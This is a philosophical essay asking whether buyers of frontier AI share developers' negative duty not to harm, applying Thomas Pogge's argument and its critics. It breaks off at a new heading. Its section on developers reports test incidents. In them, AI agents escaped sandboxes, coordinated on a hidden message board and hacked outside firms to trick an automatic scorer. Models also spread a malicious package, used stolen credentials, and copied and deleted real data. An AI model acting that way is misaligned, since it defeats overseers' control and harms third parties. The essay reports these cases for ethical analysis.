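# Do users and customers of frontier AI share the developers' duty not to harm?

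## Who buys frontier AI, and what is a negative duty?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Some of the people who do this work publicly warn that it could end in catastrophe. Customers mostly use the models for ordinary tasks. One customer might pay $20 a month for a chatbot that drafts her letters and explains her tax forms. If the developer does wrong by exposing everyone else to a serious danger, does she share in that wrong by paying for the service? Or is she a bystander, who might do well to help prevent the danger but harms nobody by paying?

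Moral philosophers distinguish between negative and positive duties. A negative duty is a duty not to harm others or wrongly put them at risk. A positive duty is a duty to help others, or to prevent harm that one is not causing. Pushing a stranger into a pond breaks a negative duty, while seeing a stranger struggling in the water and walking past breaks at most a positive one.

Pushing a stranger into the water and failing to pull one out may both end in a drowning, but most people think the push is much worse, even when avoiding it requires a large sacrifice. A person may refuse a rescue that would mean losing a leg, but may not push the stranger in to save their own leg. A rescuer who cannot reach everyone may leave one swimmer to save two, but throwing one person in to save two others seems wrong to most people. Part of the explanation may be that anyone can keep all their negative duties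 at once by leaving people alone, while nobody could answer every call for help. Positive duties therefore leave the helper some choice about whom to help and how much. The law makes a similar distinction. English courts punish the push and generally do not punish the passer-by. France and Germany make it a crime to ignore someone in danger, but the penalties are far lighter than those for killing. Some philosophers, mostly those who judge acts by their results alone, think the difference between harming and failing to help does not matter in itself.

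If the woman with the chatbot is only failing to help when she pays, she has plenty of latitude and can reasonably say that she gives her time and money to other causes, but if paying breaks a negative duty, the convenience of the chatbot is a poor excuse. Her case is hard because she neither pushes anyone nor merely walks past. She pays for a useful product from a company that, on the supposition discussed below, is endangering people. Whether that amounts to doing harm, enabling it or allowing it is disputed, though the philosopher Thomas Pogge has an argument about harmful institutions that may support the view that she does harm.

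### Three buyers

A buyer here is anyone who pays for access to a frontier model, and buyers differ a great deal. The woman is a subscriber who pays $240 a year, accepts the standard terms, and can cancel in a minute.

A bank that buys accounts for 10,000 of its staff is an enterprise customer. Even at the subscriber's price, it would spend $2.4 million a year. It has lawyers and a purchasing department, and it can question the developer before signing and take its business to a rival.

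Another kind of buyer is the integrator, a company that rents a model from a developer and builds a product around it. For example, a software company might sell dental practices an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to handle their bookings and billing. If the company pays the developer by usage, the developer earns more each time the company wins a customer. The dentists may not know whose model processes their invoices.

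People who use a chatbot without paying are users but not buyers, and every answer they get costs the developer money for computing. They may still benefit the developer by seeing advertisements, supplying data or paying later, so the question applies to them in part. But an argument based on customers' payments does not apply to them directly.

### The supposition about developers

These buyers can be blamed only if the developers are doing something wrong. This section therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers wrongly impose serious risk on other people. Imposing risk is not always wrong. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and few people conclude that all driving is wrong. But a driver who races past a school breaks a negative duty even if the car hits nobody. Whether it is wrong to impose a risk depends partly on how large the danger is, how much care the driver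 takes, whether the people at risk have agreed to it, and whether anyone could make up for the damage.

Most of the evidence on care dates from 2026 and comes from the developers. In July of that year, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, left messages for each other in internal software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, independently investigated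 the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that 700 had joined the attack, most commonly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, because the outside investigators had agreed not to study how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

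Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on operational failure. In a fuller assessment in September, it found recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, called the incidents serious, and admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It also judged such behaviour unlikely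 in ordinary use. When it rebuilt one of the exercises as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models roughly 30%, though Anthropic was unsure how much to conclude from that.

The incidents did fairly modest harm: intrusions, copied data, deleted records, and no doubt a lot of cleanup. They also happened during testing, with safeguards reduced or absent, and the model mainly responsible at OpenAI was not for sale. The woman's chatbot did not break into anything. The incidents are more troubling as evidence about precautions, because both companies lost control of their own systems in tests meant to show what those systems could do.

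The case for a *serious* risk depends much more on AI that might come later. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied to a resignation post by a colleague, Jacob Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, a qualification that the British radio station Gaydio reported but that got less attention. Hubinger was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

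Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models on people's ratings and joined OpenAI's board in September, went further that November in a series of Toronto lectures, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth and that no person, including the American president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his figure for the next year alone. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, with no slowdown, there will be a superintelligence strong enough to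 overthrow a government, whether or not it does so.

These numbers are personal judgements, unlike the 10% in a weather forecast, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. But the supposition does not depend on a precise figure. If the true chance that AI kills everyone were a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate, it would still be one in a thousand, and few people would let a private company take that risk with their lives for a better product.

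Developers look weakest on consent and compensation. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accused the leading companies of knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous "without public consent". The campaign website *Do not accept* makes the same complaint through a mock contract that lists dangers, each beginning "You accept that". An AI takeover would threaten people who have never used a chatbot as much as it would threaten subscribers. No payment could compensate the people it killed, and Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

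### Those who reject it

Many informed people think the danger is imaginary or badly exaggerated. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on the public. Warnings of extinction may also help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a technology able to end civilisation sounds as if it could also handle work emails, though he allows that the risks may be real. It is harder to explain as marketing a senior Anthropic researcher's statement that the company has no plan.

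Doubting that AI will cause human extinction is not enough reason to reject the supposition. Marcus has such doubts, and repeated them in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published the day after his boycott article. But he also fears AI-made pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, and those risks are serious enough for the supposition to hold. Someone who agrees with LeCun and also expects no lesser catastrophe would see the developers as, at worst, careless companies with some bad incidents behind them. The buyer's question would then be the familiar one of whether to do business with such companies.

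A developer might also accept that frontier AI is dangerous but deny that building it is wrong, because if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, it is better for careful people to build it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". This argument is the most serious reply to the supposition, and it could be right about one company and wrong about another. It depends on the company really being more careful than others and not speeding up the race it hopes to make safer. For a buyer who is convinced by the reply, the developer has done no wrong that the buyer could share in.

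### What a buyer can foresee

The warnings matter to buyers whether or not they are accurate, because blame depends partly on what a person could have known. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle from an ordinary shop is not to blame, but may be if the seller mentioned that it might be stolen. Pogge's argument likewise covers only harm that people can foresee and avoid.

By late 2026 the sellers of frontier AI had mentioned the risk of catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views within days. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that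 a catastrophe is likely, but it is about as formal a notice as customers could get.

Axios compared all this to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys how strange the situation is, but it omits the risk to other people, which matters most for a negative duty. A passenger's risk is mostly her own, and she can avoid it by getting off the plane. An AI subscriber who cancels is in as much danger as before, and while she pays, she may be helping to endanger others, including everyone who never signed up.

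The subscriber can fairly answer that the experts disagree and that she is in no position to judge between Hubinger and LeCun. That gives her some excuse, though perhaps not much. A driver whose mechanics disagree about the brakes should not simply believe the more optimistic one and put other people at risk. Hubinger's own qualification gives her a better answer. If present models carry little risk, then the product she is buying is not the dangerous one, and to foresee harm she would have to know what the developer does with her money. The bank and the software company can find this out more easily, because they have staff who can read the prospectus and incident reports and question the developer's sales team. The subscriber has only the news, but she renews every month, and if she has followed the news, she has known about the warnings at every renewal since September 2026.

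## How does Pogge argue that taking part in a harmful institution is doing harm?

Knowing that frontier AI is dangerous does not by itself make a subscriber responsible for the danger. She can still say that the developer does the dangerous work and that she only pays a bill. Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher who writes mainly about world poverty, has spent much of his career attacking a similar defence. He argues that people in rich countries help to cause this poverty, though they tend to see it as a misfortune they could do more to relieve. In his view, they break their duty not to harm by upholding rules on trade, lending and patents that keep people poor.

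Pogge made this case in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), answered his critics in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005) and returned to it in *Are We Violating the Human Rights of the World's Poor?* (2011). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a duty not to harm others, and this duty is stricter than the duty to help when the same thing is at stake.
2. People harm others if they help to impose social rules that foreseeably leave those others' human rights unfulfilled, when a feasible alternative set of rules would avoid this.
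3. The rules of the world economy foreseeably leave a large part of humanity without secure access to food, clean water and basic medicine, and feasible changes to the rules would prevent most of this.
4. Citizens of affluent countries help to impose those rules.
5. Citizens of affluent countries are therefore harming the global poor, unless they do enough to reform the rules or make up for the damage.

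Pogge begins by accepting the distinction his opponents usually draw between harming people and failing to help them. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007), he writes that someone who ignores a charity's appeal for $80, with the result that a child in Mali dies, has not acted as badly as someone who kills a child to gain $80. He finds it morally appalling that rich people let others starve when they could help at little cost, but he does not call that failure a violation of human rights. He wants to convince people who think their only duty to strangers is to leave them alone, and he tries to show that they are violating that duty.

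### Direct harm and harm through rules

Pogge calls harm interactional when people's own acts foreseeably and avoidably deprive others of what they need to live. For example, villagers upstream might poison the fish that people downstream eat, when they could have disposed of their waste another way. Institutional harm works through rules that people help to impose. Pogge imagines a ruler who orders farmers to hand over half their crop for export. Food becomes scarce, prices rise, and some of his subjects starve, as he could easily have foreseen.

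Pogge argues that a ruler can do harm through economic rules even without knowing who will starve. By Pogge's figures, Stalin's economic rules killed 7 to 10 million people in 1930–33, though nobody could prove that any particular victim would otherwise have survived. A court might need that proof, but Pogge thinks that for a moral judgement it is enough to know roughly how many more people die under one set of rules than under another.

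For Pogge, the harm must also be reasonably avoidable. There must be a workable alternative set of rules that would leave fewer people without what they have a human right to, and that would not create similarly serious problems. If a reform would greatly damage a culture or the natural environment, people who keep the existing rules may not be violating any negative duty.

Pogge concentrates on rules partly because he thinks the effects of ordinary purchases cannot be traced. A change of fashion in a rich country can kill hundreds of children abroad by putting their parents out of work. It can also save hundreds by creating jobs, or do both at once as orders move from one factory to another. Each purchase affects what shopkeepers, managers and workers do next, and its effects mix with those of billions of other purchases. Pogge finds this disturbing, but he calls the aim of buying only what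 makes nobody's poverty worse "pointless because we cannot possibly live up to it".

This passage is awkward for anyone who wants to use Pogge against buyers of AI. But his reason is that shoppers cannot know what their purchases do, and he judges people who can find out much more harshly. The executives of a mining company can learn whether the waste it pipes into a river is making people ill, and the harm is just as foreseeable if they never check. An AI subscriber who knows which company receives her money, and has read what it is building, knows more than Pogge's shopper and much less than his executives.

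Changing the rules can also do far more than changing one person's behaviour. In Pogge's example, a reform that costs an affluent family $900 a year might raise the incomes of hundreds of millions of poor families by $300 each, while a $900 donation would do the same for only three families. Companies that are afraid to behave better than their rivals may also accept a law that binds them all.

Pogge argues that a negative duty, meaning a duty not to do something, can require people to campaign for reform. He compares it to the duty not to make a promise and then break it. People who never promise anything fulfil that duty without doing anything, but a neighbour who agrees to water someone's garden and then lets the plants die has broken it. Similarly, people who take part in imposing rules on others must see to it that the rules protect human rights as far as is reasonably possible, while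 those who take no part have no such task.

The neighbour agreed to her task, whereas most citizens never agreed to look after the poor of other countries. Pogge argues that people can acquire such obligations without agreeing to them. For example, a hiker who breaks into a hut to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, but owes the owner for the damage whether or not he meant to pay.

### Labour, taxes and two factories

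Pogge uses "we" to mean the present citizens of affluent countries, acting together with the ruling elites of most poor ones. He holds them responsible for the recent design of the world economy, not for how earlier generations arranged it.

Few of these citizens have drafted a trade treaty, but Pogge connects them to the rules through the labour and taxes they contribute to an unjust society. A nurse's work helps to keep her country's economy going, and her taxes help to pay the officials who negotiate its treaties and the courts that enforce them. She does not have to quit her job or emigrate, because Pogge allows people to go on taking part if they also do enough to promote reform or help the victims. Some critics accept that rich states harm the poor but deny that each of their citizens therefore does so.

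Debra Satz, an American political philosopher, asked whether a laid-off American steelworker is more responsible for global poverty than a rich citizen of a poor country. Pogge answered that the steelworker certainly is not, because the rich citizen typically shares responsibility for the global rules and also for national rules that promote corruption and poverty at home. This answer doesn't settle how responsible the steelworker is, and Pogge doubts that anyone could calculate that exactly.

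The same 2005 article gives an example meant to show how people can be responsible for a harm that none of them would produce alone. Thom Brooks, a legal philosopher, quotes it in *Collective Responsibility for Severe Poverty*. Two factories release chemicals into a river. Either factory's chemicals would be harmless alone, but the mixture is highly toxic and kills many people downstream. Both owners know all the facts. Pogge argues that because their positions are symmetrical, we must hold both responsible or neither. Holding neither responsible would be absurd, because both could then carry on. He concludes that both are harming the people downstream.

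Suppose the mixture kills 100 people. As long as the other factory is releasing its chemicals, each owner's decision makes the difference between no deaths and 100. Adding their contributions together gives 200 deaths, so it makes no sense to divide the harm into shares that sum to the whole. This helps to explain why Pogge could write, in another 2005 article, that each owner is responsible for *most* of the harm. Each owner's chemicals would be harmless on their own, but he is releasing them where they mix with the other's.

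The example is persuasive, but it assumes that each contribution is necessary. Either owner could save everyone by stopping, whereas the nurse could not change a single tariff by refusing to pay her taxes. If there were a thousand factories, and the river were just as deadly with 999 of them, no owner could save anybody by stopping alone. Pogge's reasoning still has some force in that case, because it would seem absurd to let all thousand carry on, but he would need a further principle to show that each owner does harm. Ser-Min Shei rejects such a principle. According to Daskal's *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (2013), Shei thinks that a person who makes no noticeable difference to a collective harm is harming someone only if she aims at the harm or is responsible for what the others do. Typical citizens of rich countries meet neither condition.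 Daskal finds this test too restrictive.

Brooks accepts for the sake of argument that both factory owners are responsible, but disputes that their shares are roughly equal. He thinks it would be strange to blame them equally if one factory stayed below a safe limit while the other released ten times that limit. Courts, similarly, usually punish a murderer's accomplice less severely than the murderer. He also points out that some poverty has causes other than the global rules, such as the tsunami of 2004. Both points seem right, but the first may not weaken Pogge's argument much. Pogge does not claim that shares are strictly equal, and according to Daskal he accepts that people with more power to change an injustice, or who gain more from it, bear more responsibility. Brooks also thinks Pogge's reasoning would cover two owners who did not know about each other. But Pogge's owners are fully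 informed, and if they were not, they could not have foreseen the deaths.

### Worse off than what?

Harming people normally means making them worse off, so we need to know what to compare their situation with. Mathias Risse, a German political philosopher, raised this question in the exchange that led to Pogge's 2005 reply. He argued that the global order compares well with the past, since people have on the whole become much richer and longer-lived over the last two centuries. An order under which people have made such progress might be far from perfect without harming the poor.

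Pogge replied that he asks how the present rules affect individuals, whereas Risse discussed how a system of sovereign states that began in the fifteenth century has affected whole societies, usually as measured by income per head. A country's average income can rise while most of its people become poorer, and Pogge thinks Nigeria's oil revenues have had that kind of effect.

Pogge also argues that an institution can be an improvement and still do harm. Black Americans were better off under the segregation laws of the South than they had been under slavery, but those laws still harmed them. Similarly, a military junta is not a benefactor just because the previous junta was worse. Pogge argues that institutions can harm people even if those people would be poorer still in a state of nature, a world without social rules. If that comparison were enough to rule out harm, slave owners would have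 done no harm as long as their slaves lived no worse than people would in a state of nature.

Suppose that 100 million people were poor a generation ago and 80 million are poor now. Without any common economic rules, 90 million would be poor now, and under a feasible reform only 60 million would be. The present rules look beneficial compared with the past or with having no common rules. Pogge compares them with the reform, and concludes that the people who impose the present rules are harming the extra 20 million. He chooses this comparison because he bases his account of harm on justice. In his view, rules are unjust if they foreseeably and avoidably leave human rights unfulfilled, and imposing unjust rules on people harms them.

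The segregation case shows that people can be better off than in a terrible past and still suffer harm. It gives weaker support to Pogge's own comparison with the best feasible alternative. Segregation laws excluded people from schools and jobs by force, so the harm is easy to see without imagining such an alternative. It is less obvious that the shortfall of 20 million is a harm if the present rules merely helped fewer people than better ones would.

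Even if Pogge has chosen the right comparison, someone has to work out how much poverty global institutions cause, and Satz doubted that he had recognised how hard this is. Many economists look for the causes inside poor countries, and Rawls thought that a society's political culture mattered most. Several Asian countries grew rich under the same global rules that others blame for their poverty. Pogge answers with an analogy from teaching. The differences in his students' performance must come from the students, but the teacher and the library still affect how well the whole class does, and a racist teacher can hold some students back.

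Pogge cites evidence that particular trade and patent rules harm the poor. One study found that at the end of the 1990s, rich countries' tariffs on manufactured goods were on average four times as high for goods from poor countries as for goods from other rich countries. Another estimate was that such protection cost poor countries $700 billion a year in lost exports. International patent rules gave drug companies 20-year monopolies, which made many medicines too expensive for poor people and encouraged research on the diseases of the rich. Pogge proposed paying inventors according to how much their drugs reduce disease and letting other firms make cheap copies. He thought this change could eventually halve the number of deaths from poverty, which he put at 18 million a year.

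These figures are more than twenty years old, but they make it hard to believe that global rules have no effect on poverty. They do not show that Pogge is right that better rules would prevent *most* severe poverty. Pogge admits that solid evidence about global rules is hard to get, because there is only one world to observe. As Daskal notes, Risse accepted Pogge's test for the sake of argument in other work and still thought that Pogge greatly exaggerated what the available reforms could achieve.

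A defender of the rules might add that poor countries agreed to them when they joined the World Trade Organization. Pogge replies that dictators signed for several of those countries, that small children never agreed, and that a country that stayed out would have found it even harder to sell its goods abroad. A drowning man may sensibly give up everything he owns to be rescued, but his consent does little to justify the rescuer's demand.

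### Are the duties really negative?

The most damaging objection, I think, concerns whether Pogge has kept his promise to rely only on negative duties.

Daskal compares an institution that kills people with one that fails to rescue them. The duties not to take part in them both look negative, because a person can fulfill either by staying away. But the duty to stay out of the institution that fails to rescue people depends on the duty to rescue, so if the duty to rescue is weaker than the duty not to kill, the duty to stay out is weaker too.

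Pogge's test does not distinguish causing poverty from failing to prevent it. Daskal imagines a rich society that begins trading with a poor one and dictates the terms. Some people in the poor society stay poor, though different terms would have lifted them out of poverty at low cost. By Pogge's test, the rich society is harming them. But nothing in the story shows that trade made anyone poor, and the poverty may have existed before trade began. The rich society has certainly failed to prevent poverty, perhaps disgracefully. To accuse it of breaking a negative duty, we would need evidence that its terms made matters worse.

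Pogge sometimes seems to recognise the difference between rules that cause harm and rules that fail to prevent it. His list of ways in which institutions can leave people badly off includes rules that merely leave a natural misfortune unrelieved, and he accepts that supporting such rules may not violate a negative duty. Elsewhere he finds it baffling to sort the deaths under a set of rules into those the rules cause and those they fail to prevent. This is hard, but not always impossible. A patent rule that forbids a local factory to make a cheap copy of a drug blocks people from getting medicine they could otherwise have had, whereas a rule that offers no reward for research into a tropical disease leaves patients without a drug that nobody has invented. Daskal's objection therefore limits Pogge's argument but does not defeat it. Citizens of rich countries may still be harming the poor through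 some of the rules they uphold, but Pogge cannot prove this just by describing better rules.

Rowan Cruft objects that positive duties matter more than Pogge allows. In *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005), Cruft observes that Pogge's approach makes reform as urgent as a killer's obligation to stop killing. He argues that people have positive duties in this world and would have them even in a just one. Pogge replies that he never denied that positive duties exist, including some unrelated to human rights. He had also conceded in the 2002 book that promoting reform means doing something positive. He still calls the obligation to promote it negative for people who would otherwise be harming the victims by upholding the rules. That is reasonable if upholding the rules does harm the victims, so the answer to Cruft depends on the answer to Daskal.

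Corinna Mieth, whose objection Daskal also discusses, argues that a duty is negative only if people can fulfil it by simply refraining from something. To refrain, Pogge's citizens would have to stop working and paying taxes, but AI buyers need only cancel. Daskal's objection also has less force against frontier developers if, as supposed, they wrongly impose serious risk. A company that trains a dangerous model creates a new danger, whereas the trading society in Daskal's story may only have left an old one in place.

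## Does the argument carry over from citizens to customers?

Pogge wrote about citizens who pay taxes to a state. The woman with the chatbot pays a company, by choice, for something she wants to use. To reach her, his argument needs different premises. The version below is a reconstruction, not something Pogge has argued himself:

1. Everyone has a duty not to harm others or wrongly put them at risk, and this duty is stricter than the duty to help when the same thing is at stake.
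2. People break this duty if they help to sustain an enterprise that foreseeably puts others at serious risk, when there is a feasible way of running it that would avoid most of the risk.
3. Frontier developers foreseeably put everyone at serious risk, and they could feasibly avoid most of it by working more slowly or more carefully.
4. Buyers help to sustain the developers by paying them.
5. Buyers are therefore breaking a negative duty, unless they do enough to make AI development safer or to make up for their part in it.

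The first premise differs from Pogge's only in mentioning risk, though it is surprisingly hard to explain why a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results. The third premise mostly restates the supposition about developers, apart from the word "feasibly". A company that slowed down alone might lose its customers to less careful rivals. But all the companies could slow down together, or governments could make them, and that is probably enough for Pogge, who asks only whether a workable alternative exists. It may not be enough to justify blaming one company for failing to bring that alternative about. The fourth premise is a factual claim about money, and whether it is true depends on how developers fund their work.

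The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the one that differs most from Pogge's argument. His premise was about social rules that people cannot escape, whereas the new one is about a business. Under the new premise, anyone who helps to sustain a wrongdoer is also a wrongdoer. Critics rejected that step even when Pogge applied it to citizens.

### What a group does and what its members do

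Steinhoff (2012), in *Why ‘We’ Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, grants for the sake of argument that rich states harm the poor, but denies that this means their citizens do too. He complains that Pogge moves from blaming states to blaming citizens "between commas", in phrases such as "our governments, hence we".

In some of his counterexamples, a member of a group logically cannot commit the group's violation. Suppose a government has a duty not to veto a United Nations resolution that would help an oppressed people, and vetoes it anyway. A plumber in that country cannot have violated the same duty, because plumbers have no veto. Similarly, a football team can break the rules by fielding too many players, but no single player can.

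Pogge could reply that the plumber has violated some other duty, perhaps a duty not to support a government that misuses its veto. Steinhoff argues that membership alone does not establish this either. He imagines a government that unjustly kills one of its citizens and his foreign girlfriend. The man belonged to the state that killed her, but it would be absurd to say that he wronged her. He would have had to do something that connected him to the killing. Pogge points to citizens' labour and taxes, but Steinhoff doubts that these harm the poor. He thinks the average citizen's marginal effect is zero or close to it. If people in rich countries stopped working and moved to the woods, they would also stop buying what poor countries export.

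The logical point also holds for AI. A subscriber cannot break the developer's duty not to train a dangerous model, because she does not train models. If she is breaking a duty, it must be one of her own, such as a duty not to fund people who endanger others. Steinhoff's examples are compatible with such a duty, but someone has to argue for it.

Steinhoff also argues from self-defence. Pogge accuses affluent citizens of actively taking part in a crime against humanity, which he considers the largest in history though not the worst. People who take part in killing the innocent normally lose their own right not to be attacked. Yet Pogge called most of those who died in the World Trade Center in 2001 innocent, meaning that they had done nothing to justify lethal force against them. Practically all of them worked in the world economy and paid taxes, so Steinhoff thinks Pogge's accusation is inconsistent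 with calling them innocent.

Nobody thinks that a person endangered by AI may attack a subscriber to make her cancel her subscription. This is a good reason to deny that the subscriber is taking part in a mass killing, but she may still be doing something wrong. Steinhoff concedes that citizens might be harming the poor in some way too minor to violate their human rights. Milder force also seems less outrageous against buyers than against taxpayers. It would be monstrous to drive citizens into the woods to stop them upholding the world economy, but governments routinely ban the sale of unsafe products.

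### Angela and her townspeople

In Steinhoff's main example, a strongwoman called Angela collects taxes in a small town in a lawless region. She imprisons people who refuse to pay, but also provides protection, schools and health services. The townspeople foresee that she will one day spend part of the money on hiring 100 minions to help her push a big rock off a cliff, onto a boarding house full of poor people. She does so, although 70 minions would have been enough, and many of the residents die.

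Steinhoff concludes that Angela and all the minions are guilty of murder or manslaughter and that the taxpaying townspeople are guilty of nothing. The people in the boarding house could justifiably kill the minions to save themselves, but not the townspeople. His verdict does not depend on who made a difference. There were 30 more minions than the push needed, so any one of them could have stayed at home without saving anybody, but he is still guilty because he joined in. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who wants to clear herself has to argue that paying is different from joining in the push, not merely that the company would manage without her $20.

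The verdict is convincing, but the townspeople have two good excuses. They would go to prison if they refused to pay, and their money also funds a school and a clinic. Suppose instead that Angela taxes nobody and owns a bathhouse that charges $20 a month. It is the nicest place in town, but anyone can wash at home. Everybody knows that she will spend part of the revenue on the rock.

The bathers are still not murderers. They do not push, and nobody in the boarding house could justify killing a man on his way to the sauna. But they now seem guilty of something, because they paid only for the pleasure of hot water, whereas Angela would have locked up the original townspeople if they had refused to pay.

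People need an excuse only for something that would otherwise be wrong. If paying Angela were innocent, the threat of prison would add nothing to the townspeople's defence, and removing the threat should not change our view of them. It does seem to change our view, which suggests that there was something wrong with knowingly paying her all along. Steinhoff could answer that the bathers are callous, or that they are passing up an easy chance to discourage a murder, and that neither fault breaks a negative duty. The example alone cannot settle whether that answer is right.

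His discussion of war gives him a further reply. Following the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, he distinguishes a farmer, whose crops meet soldiers' needs as human beings, from a munitions worker, whose products meet their needs as soldiers. The farmer contributes to an unjust war but violates nobody's rights by going about his usual business, unless he deliberately supports the war, for example with extra payments. A bather's money is more like the farmer's grain than like a shell, since Angela could spend it on anything. But the farmer's grain also feeds children, and nobody could reasonably expect him to give up his work, whereas the bather would only have to give up a bath.

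Angela also differs from an AI developer because she means to kill. In a closer comparison, she would be digging for gold under the rock and want nobody to get hurt, but her foreman would have told the whole town that there is a one-in-ten chance of the rock coming down. The bathers would then be funding recklessness instead of murder, so there would be less blame for them to share. Suppose the foreman adds that the present tunnels are fairly safe and only the deeper ones worry him, much as Hubinger said of present models. A bather might hope that his money pays for the safe tunnels, but he couldn't tell without knowing something about Angela's accounts.

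### Citizens and customers

Removing the threat of prison changed our view of the townspeople, and real buyers face no such threat. The state can fine or imprison a nurse who withholds her taxes, while a subscriber who cancels only loses access to a chatbot. A bank or a software company may feel that it has to buy because its competitors do. That commercial pressure is real, and it might excuse a good deal if the firm's survival depended on buying, but it is different from a threat of punishment by the state.

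Customers can also opt out more easily than taxpayers. Steinhoff argues that if paying taxes breaks a negative duty, the only way to keep the duty is to become a hermit, which nobody could demand of a mother with young children. According to Wringe, in *Enforcing the Global Economic Order, Violating the Rights of the Poor*, Saladin Meckled-Garcia, another critic of Pogge, holds that agents violate rights only if they unreasonably impose a loss or a risk, and that they do so unreasonably only if they could have followed some reasonable principle that avoids it. Ordinary people arguably have no reasonable way of staying out of the world economy, but they can follow the principle of not paying for a frontier chatbot, as everyone did until a few years ago.

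Switching frontier developers is only a partial exit, though it may still matter. Wringe imagines someone speeding a dying patient to hospital who can take either of two equally fast roads. If the driver picks the busier one, he imposes risk unreasonably, even though he would have endangered somebody on either road. Similarly, a hospital that needed a frontier model might owe it to other people to buy from the most careful developer.

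Steinhoff clears citizens of responsibility by contrasting them with a lawyer's client. He says that a client who learns that her lawyer threatens people at gunpoint to make them sign contracts should fire the lawyer. A citizen is more like someone living under an "Überfirm", a law firm that has taken over the whole country, crushes its competitors and charges fees that nobody can refuse. This contrast is awkward for AI customers because a subscriber, like the client, can fire the firm.

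The lawyer at least acts for her client, whereas an AI company does not act for its customers. Pogge argues that politicians and negotiators use powers that citizens have delegated to them. Steinhoff replies that voters merely try to influence a power that exists whether they like it or not. In his example, a nasty corporation holds a worldwide election for its chief executive for publicity, and two women in Sudan vote for the least bad candidate. The winner has the company's private army invade Liberia in the name of everyone who elected him. The invasion is clearly not the women's act. Steinhoff does think that people who vote for a known war criminal can share the guilt for his wars. But customers did not vote for an AI developer's chief executive, and the developer does not claim to train its models in their name. Whichever philosopher is right about voters, a company's acts are less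 attributable to its customers than a government's acts are to its voters.

Customers also have less say over the rules than citizens, who can vote, join a party or stand for office. A subscriber can only accept the terms or leave. Enterprise customers can bargain, but usually over price and data protection, not over how fast the developer trains its next model. Most subscribers are citizens too, and if Pogge is right, they may share responsibility for their country's weak AI laws. But so may citizens who have never used a chatbot, so this gives no special reason to criticise people for buying.

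An AI company is probably not the kind of institution Pogge had in mind. States enforce trade and patent rules on people who never agreed to them, whereas a developer's terms of service bind only its customers. The developer does impose a danger on everyone else, but in Pogge's terms this is closer to interactional harm, like the villagers poisoning the river, than to an institutional violation. The market for AI looks more like an institution, because competition pushes every company to move faster and none of them sets the pace alone. But governments make the laws that permit this competition, and on Pogge's argument citizens would be to blame for those laws.

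Representation and influence over the rules are supposed to connect citizens to the wrong, while coercion and the difficulty of leaving help to excuse them. Both the connections and the excuses are much weaker for buyers, so I doubt that Pogge's argument applies to them as participants in an unjust order. It would have to apply to them as people who pay someone they know is endangering others, which is a simpler accusation and relies less on Pogge.

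### Does a risk wrong anyone if nothing happens?

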